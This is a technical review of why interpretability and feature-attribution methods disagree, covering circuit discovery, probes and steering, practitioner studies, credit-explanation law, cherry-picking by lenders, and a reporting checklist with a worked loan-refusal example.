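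How much circuits differ also depends on how accuracy is defined. A circuit passes the IOI test if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained only to get the answer right with circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.06 for those trained only on the answer and 0.34 for those trained to match the probabilities. Some of the variety therefore arises because the circuits have to reproduce very little of what the model does.

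### Faithful but unfamiliar

Different discovery methods can disagree too. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) introduce CircuitKIT, a software library that runs many of these methods. They compared six of them on IOI in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified the heads involved by hand. The patching score is measured with everything outside the circuit set to its values from the corrupted run, and the ablation score with everything outside the circuit set to zero. A score of 1 on either means that the circuit fully recovers the behaviour.

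| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Known heads among its top 15 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP (a variant with a curved path) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| IBCircuit (learns which components to keep) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T (tracks relevant signals forward) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

CD-T was about as faithful as the best methods, but none of the 15 known heads were among its top 15 components. There are simpler explanations for this than a second mechanism. Twelve of the 15 components were MLPs, which could not match because the list of known components contains only heads. The other three were heads, and three heads picked at random would miss all the known ones about 72% of the time. The faithfulness scores are also for a larger circuit, which may include known heads ranked below the top 15.

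The two faithfulness scores also conflict. EAP-GP ties for first place on the patching score but comes fifth on the ablation score, although it found the largest number of known heads. A researcher who reported only one score could make EAP-GP look like one of the best methods or one of the worst.

### One mechanism behind many circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes the strongest case against treating different circuits as different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues showed models a sequence of unrelated words, then repeated part of it, and the models had to copy the word that came next the first time. They varied only how common the words were. Using ACDC, they found 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

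Circuits for common and rare words differed slightly in every model, by more than chance would explain. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 between circuits for words of different frequency and 0.385 between circuits from repeated searches at the same frequency. By this measure, the model seems to process rare words slightly differently from common ones.

The team then tested whether these differences affected performance by taking the connections that appeared at every frequency and adding those found at only one. The added connections helped with words of other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as with words of the frequency where they were found, which suggests they weren't specialised. On their own, the added connections solved none of the prompts. The connections that appeared at most of the frequencies recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every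 model except the smallest.

Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit tests detected this difference. This makes the negative result on word frequency much more convincing.

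The result doesn't directly contradict Chen and colleagues, who deliberately searched for alternatives to circuits they had already found. ACDC wasn't set up to avoid the usual connections, and changing the frequency of words is a mild change. Both sets of experiments are consistent with circuits that share a small core and differ in many connections that can substitute for one another. The core can also vary somewhat. In the copying task, the connections found at every frequency recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy, and those found at most frequencies supplied nearly all the rest.

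The way researchers test a circuit can hide conflicts between methods. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits tested this way may both look complete because each includes many connections that its search left out.

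### When probes and interventions disagree

A probe can read a concept perfectly from an activation even when ablating that concept doesn't change the model's output. Later parts of the network may not use the information, or the model may use it but have another copy elsewhere. The ablation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

An intervention can also mislead in the other direction, by changing the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, which Makelov and colleagues reported in 2024.

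Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, u and v. The first, u, is 1 for a positive film review and −1 for a negative one, but no later component uses it. The second, v, is 0 on every real review, though changing it would change the output. The model classifies reviews by a different mechanism. Patching either number alone from one review into the other therefore doesn't change the output.

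Now suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between u and v, copying that part of a negative review's activation into a positive review's. The positive review's activation changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the output changes because v is now −1. The probe and the patch both misleadingly suggest that the model uses this direction to judge reviews.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of evidence using concepts known in advance. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained probes and several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The SAE features separated the concepts well on correlational measures. Most features predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features.

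They then chose the SAE feature that correlated most with each concept and set it to five times its highest normal value, a technique called steering. Selectivity is the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on the others. For the SAEs in their main comparison, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. At 0.25, the side effects added up to four times the intended effect. That total covers up to nine values of the other concepts, such as "past tense" or "news", so a typical side effect was still smaller than the intended effect.

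These side effects occurred because each SAE feature affected several concepts, not because the features interacted. Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. A feature can therefore detect sentiment cleanly but control it poorly. Mueller and colleagues cite work by Arad and colleagues in which the features that detect a concept in the input hardly overlapped with those that control it in the output.

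The size of the side effects may depend partly on the test. Five times the highest normal value is extreme and could trigger responses that never occur in ordinary use. The team also measured the effects with probes on the model's last layer rather than from the text it produced, so some of the side effects could appear in the probe results without changing the model's answers.

### Poor methods, several mechanisms or unstated assumptions

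Researchers interpret these conflicts in three ways, and each interpretation explains some of them. The first is that the methods are not yet good enough. This is clearly right about attribution patching, whose results can be checked against the correct values from activation patching. It also explains circuits that change because a researcher used too few prompts.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) argue that better search will not be enough, because the wrong circuit can get the better faithfulness score. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and called one better if it matched the full model's answer on more new prompts. For circuits found by four discovery methods, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

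They blame the replaced signals, which give the circuit inputs it would never receive in the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that the score consistently ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals, which reversed the ranking in 96 pairs. The replaced signals therefore contributed to these errors, but because the team selected the pairs, the result doesn't show how often replaced signals cause such errors in general.

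The choice of replacement made a large difference. The team also altered a published circuit for comparing years, swapping out between one connection and three-quarters of them. Among these altered versions, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values were resampled and in 53.4% when they were zeros. This comparison favours resampling, because the test that defined which circuit was better also used resampled values.

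Better methods can't remove every conflict. In the two-head example, noising and denoising give opposite results even when both are measured exactly. The second interpretation, that a model has several mechanisms for the same behaviour, fits that example when either head is enough on its own, and it also fits backup heads. The evidence for it is weaker for whole circuits. Running a circuit alone shows that its connections can produce the answer, but the intact model may not use them that way. The shared connections are important in Chen and colleagues' results, which suggests partial redundancy rather than several complete mechanisms.

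The third interpretation is that researchers don't state assumptions their conclusions depend on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list some of these assumptions. A claim based on patching may assume that the circuit includes every route to the output and that patching doesn't activate a dormant one. A claim based on an SAE may assume that its dictionary matches the directions the model uses. They cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, which makes the last assumption doubtful.

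None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section setting out such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the omission is. They also report finding no such section in 30 other papers, but the coders saw only basic details of those papers, such as titles and abstracts, which would rarely reveal one.

Unstated assumptions explain the widest range of conflicts. The two-head example depends on the direction of patching, the forum experiment on what counts as an absent head, and the film-review example on whether the patch opens a new route. But an assumption can be stated and still be false, such as the assumption that patching activates no dormant route.

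The interpretations predict different results, so researchers can often test which one applies. If a gradient method caused the conflict, activation patching on the disputed component should remove the conflict. If the component is redundant, noising and denoising should give different results, and removing it together with its substitute should have a much larger effect than removing either alone. If a patch activated an unusual pathway, its effect should shrink or disappear when researchers use only activations that occur on real prompts. For two competing circuits, the most direct test is to remove one from the intact model and check whether the other still produces the behaviour.

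## How people choose between explanations, and what to report

Testing explanations against the model takes work, and few people seem to do it. Krishna and colleagues also asked the 25 people who compared COMPAS explanations which ones they would rely on and how they dealt with conflicting explanations in their own work. Fourteen had run into such conflicts, and only two of those 14 suggested measuring something like faithfulness.

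### Which explanation people rely on

Thirteen of the participants came from universities and 12 from companies. Each saw five pairs of explanations of a neural network's predictions, with the features shown as coloured bars. The team told them to assume the network had correctly rated the defendant high-risk. Anyone who saw at least some disagreement in a pair then chose one explanation or answered "it depends".

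Participants answered "it depends" instead of choosing a method in 38% of conflicts. They chose KernelSHAP at a rate of 66.7% and gradient times input at a rate of 7.0%. Each rate must cover only the conflicts where that method was one of the two shown, because 66.7% and 38% add up to more than 100%. If the 15 possible pairs came up about equally often, participants chose KernelSHAP in roughly 28 of 42 answers.

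Participants gave three main reasons for their choices:

- the method's reputation, such as the theory in its paper or how recent it was (33%);
- a better fit with their intuition about the case (32%);
- a habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data (23%).

The first and third reasons don't depend on the explanation on the screen. Someone who always uses SHAP for tables would have chosen it whatever the bars showed. The habit makes some sense for features such as sex, which can't change by a tiny amount, but less for age or the number of previous crimes.

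One of the "it depends" answers was better than any of these reasons. The participant wanted to know whether the aim was to compare the defendant with some baseline person or to understand the network's behaviour near this input. Knowing the aim would settle many conflicts between the gradient and KernelSHAP.

The pairs of explanations shown to participants probably disagreed more than those in a typical conflict. The paper's main text describes choosing cases with high disagreement, but an appendix describes choosing those with the highest rank correlation, which would select for agreement. Most participants saw substantial disagreement, which fits the main text's description better.

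The paper's introduction also reports that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure how to resolve conflicts. That figure is 12 of the 14 people who had noticed conflicts, and those 12 are 48% of all 25 participants. Twenty of the 25 had used explanation methods at work, 19 of those answered the questions about conflicts, and 14 of the 19 had noticed any. Seven of the 14 had a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method or one with good documentation, and five were unsure how to resolve conflicts.

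### Why choosing by intuition is circular

Preferring the explanation that looks more sensible is reasonable if the model is already known to rely on sensible features. It is circular if the user is trying to find out whether the model does, because the user picks the explanation by assuming that it does and then treats the explanation as evidence for that assumption.

Suppose an auditor checks 100 models, 20 of which rely on a feature they shouldn't use. For each model, one of two methods correctly reports whether the model has this fault, and the other gets it wrong. If the auditor always believes the more sensible explanation, the one that says the model doesn't use the feature, they will be right about the 80 sound models but miss all 20 faulty ones. If they toss a coin instead, they will be right about only half the models on average, but they will find about ten of the faults.

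Something similar could have happened in the study, where one participant remarked that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, which might be a sign of bias in the data. If the network did rely on race, an auditor who preferred the more natural-looking explanation would have missed it. Knowing that the prediction was correct wouldn't help the auditor, because a model can make a correct prediction for a bad reason.

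Intuition is still useful for deciding what to test. For example, if an explanation ranks race first, one can check that by querying the model directly.

### What people like and what helps them

People can prefer an explanation that makes them worse at predicting the model. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) asked people to guess what a detector would decide about a text, before and after they saw explanations of its decisions. They rated LIME more useful than SHAP or Anchor, but those who saw LIME's explanations did about 13% worse afterwards. Those who saw SHAP's did best, though their improvement wasn't statistically significant.

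Preferences also vary between studies. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten researchers judged explanations of a model that detects design shortcuts in software. They rated LIME above SHAP on most qualities, whereas Krishna and colleagues' participants preferred SHAP to LIME. The widest gap the paper describes was for causality, where LIME averaged 4.10 and SHAP 3.10, although neither method establishes causes by itself.

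Some of these preferences are about presentation. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), 12 of the clinicians surveyed favoured LIME's display for reasons such as its helpful shading of important phrases, which could also be applied to SHAP scores. Preferences also varied with experience. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports a survey about image classifiers in which people who had used explanation tools preferred ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned examples, while those who hadn't preferred ACE, which groups image regions into concepts.

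Only 4 of the 15 language-processing experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) felt that their explanation methods met their goals. Most used SHAP or LIME, and some added other methods to compare the results. In a survey for *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 44.1% of practitioners said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Running a second method is of limited use to them, because if the two methods conflict, they can only choose between them by preference.

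### Showing people the disagreement

Instead of choosing, an analyst could show people the conflict and let it make them more careful. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested a version of this idea. They asked 178 people to decide whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. Each person got one of four kinds of help:

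- the model's prediction alone;
- the prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted;
- the same, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that;
- the prediction, with the first model's evidence on both sides highlighted.

Over-reliance was the share of the eight wrong predictions that a person agreed with. It was significantly lower when people saw the second model's dissenting explanation than when they saw a single supporting explanation, and accuracy didn't differ significantly. It was also lower than when people saw one model's evidence on both sides, so the benefit didn't come simply from giving people more to read.

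This is encouraging, but the study didn't test conflicting attribution methods. The second model gave a different answer, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients give different reasons for the same answer. The fourth kind of help is closer to a conflict between attribution methods, and it worked less well. No group saw the second model's prediction without its explanation, so just learning that another model disagreed might account for the effect. People who saw the second model's prediction and explanation also reported the least trust in the first model. That did little harm here because the team chose reviews on which the first model was right only 60% of the time, compared with its usual 87%. Distrust would do more harm with a model that was nearly always right.

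*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that people notice inconsistency. In a study of 16 people, participants named inconsistencies in ChatGPT's responses as one factor in how much they relied on it. But asking follow-up questions led them to change only 3 of 47 answers.

In the case studies for *XALIGN*, attribution methods agreed on strongly influential features and disagreed on those with weak or scattered effects. A side-by-side display can therefore help an analyst separate conflicts over the main reasons from conflicts over minor ones. A small evaluation of XALIGN suggests that the tool suits people who already understand the basics of attribution, which most loan applicants don't.

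### When the law requires reasons

Lenders can't always leave a conflict between explanations unresolved. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision. Saying that an applicant missed the qualifying score isn't enough. Lenders generally list no more than four reasons.

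The requirement doesn't name a method for finding the principal reasons, so the choice of attribution method can determine which reasons an applicant is given. The Shapley values that the Wells Fargo researchers proposed, for example, could produce a different list with a different baseline. FinRegLab, an organisation that studies technology in lending, notes in its summary of the paper by Krishna and colleagues that there is no official or consistent way to resolve conflicts between explanation tools.

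European law is less settled. The General Data Protection Regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in a non-binding recital, and lawyers dispute how far the right extends. Article 86 of the AI Act provides for "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions that involve high-risk systems. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current attribution methods would be adequate under the Act unless developers disclose more than the scores.

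A court might require less, because the American duty concerns a single refusal. A list of attributions could describe that refusal correctly even if it revealed little about other people's refusals.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

A lender that must explain its decisions usually also chooses the explanation method. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways a company can get the explanation it wants without changing the model. It can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that uses random sampling until it gets a result it likes. Each of the possible explanations may be technically correct, so an applicant would have trouble showing that anything was wrong.

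The motive could be to hide discrimination or shift blame after an accident. A company could also steer people towards a profitable product, or give unwanted applicants advice they can't follow. Goethals and colleagues see less of a problem when everyone has the same goal, such as when a company's own data scientists are debugging a model.

Their credit example uses counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would reverse a decision. They ran ten algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian dataset. One algorithm changed only the applicant's bank account status, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. A lender that wanted to avoid mentioning sex could report one of the first two explanations.

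An even simpler trick is to choose a convenient baseline, because many attribution methods give no credit to a feature that matches its baseline. A lender could compare a 62-year-old only with other 62-year-olds, and age would disappear from the reasons however heavily the model penalised it. The choice could look fair because it compares similar people, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients would still satisfy completeness.

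Rerunning a method can be just as effective. Suppose a sampling method lists age among the top four reasons in 80% of runs. If the runs are independent, a lender that runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one list without age.

### Fixing the method in advance

The lender loses much of this freedom if it has to fix the method, baseline, settings and random seeds before it sees any explanations. It then can't tailor the choice to one applicant, and an auditor can repeat the calculation. In the short term, Goethals and colleagues recommend requiring companies to disclose their methods and settings. In the longer term, they want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation, with independent audits and a say for the people affected.

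Disclosure afterwards is much weaker. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define cherry-picking as reporting an explanation that isn't the best one by the criterion the provider claims to use. They simulated a provider that claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the code would have found nothing wrong after checking ten cases, and eight cherry-picked explanations after checking 100.

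Quality scores also didn't reliably reveal when the provider had avoided the sensitive features. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations that avoided them needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones, so they looked better by the stated criterion. These experiments used counterfactual explanations, but attributions have the same main problem. Someone who repeats the calculation can confirm that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation, but can't tell how many other procedures the provider tried first.

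Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend declaring the random seeds in advance or combining results from several seeds. They also recommend that sectors such as banking agree on shared standards. A lender could also file its procedure with an auditor before using it, which would prove when the lender chose it.

A lender could still manipulate the explanations by trying several methods on past applicants and committing to one that usually keeps age off the list. A sector-wide standard would prevent this, but a lender could then design its model to look unbiased under that standard. Hinns and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues in which biased models produced LIME and SHAP explanations that looked unbiased. Auditors therefore also need to query the model directly.

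### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution means little without the assumptions behind it, and they propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. When explanations of one prediction conflict, nine items cover the most important choices. An invented loan refusal shows how to fill them in.

The lender's model uses six features and refuses anyone with a risk score above 1.5. A typical approved applicant scores 0. Compared with that person, the refused applicant's debt adds 0.7 to the score, the length of the loan adds 0.3, a short time in the job adds 0.1 and a new bank account adds 0.05. Low income and low savings together add min(1, i + s), where i and s measure how far each falls short of the approved applicant's level. Here i is 1 and s is 0.5, so the total score is 2.15. Two methods give these attributions:

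| Method | Income | Debt | Loan length | Savings | Time in job | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The report could then read:

| Item | What to state | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the explanation should answer, in one sentence | How much did each feature raise this applicant's risk score, compared with a typical approved applicant? |
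| Output score | The exact number explained | The risk score, before conversion to a probability: 2.15, with refusal above 1.5 |
| Baseline | The comparison, and who chose it and when | One typical approved applicant, chosen by the lender before this application |
| Removal rule | What replaces an absent feature | The approved applicant's value |
| Settings | Sample sizes, seeds, steps and feature groups | All 64 sets of features for Shapley values; a straight path with 300 steps for Integrated Gradients; no random sampling |
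| Methods run | Every method tried, including any with unwelcome results | Shapley values and Integrated Gradients |
| Agreement above chance | The scores, with the level expected by chance | Two of the top three features match (0.67, against 0.50 by chance); rank correlation 0.89, against 0 by chance |
| Tests | What happened when someone changed the input | Score with debt at the approved applicant's level: 1.45. With income at that level: 1.65. With savings at that level: 2.15. With both income and savings: 1.15 |
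| Unresolved conflicts | What the methods still disagree about, and the likely cause | Whether income or debt ranks first, and whether loan length or savings ranks third; income and savings interact in the model |

The two methods rank the same four features highest, so a notice that listed all four in no particular order wouldn't depend on which method the lender used, but a notice that listed only three would. The applicant can also learn from the tests, but not from either list of attributions, that reducing debt to the approved applicant's level is the only change to a single feature that would reverse the refusal, and that extra savings would make no difference unless income rose as well.
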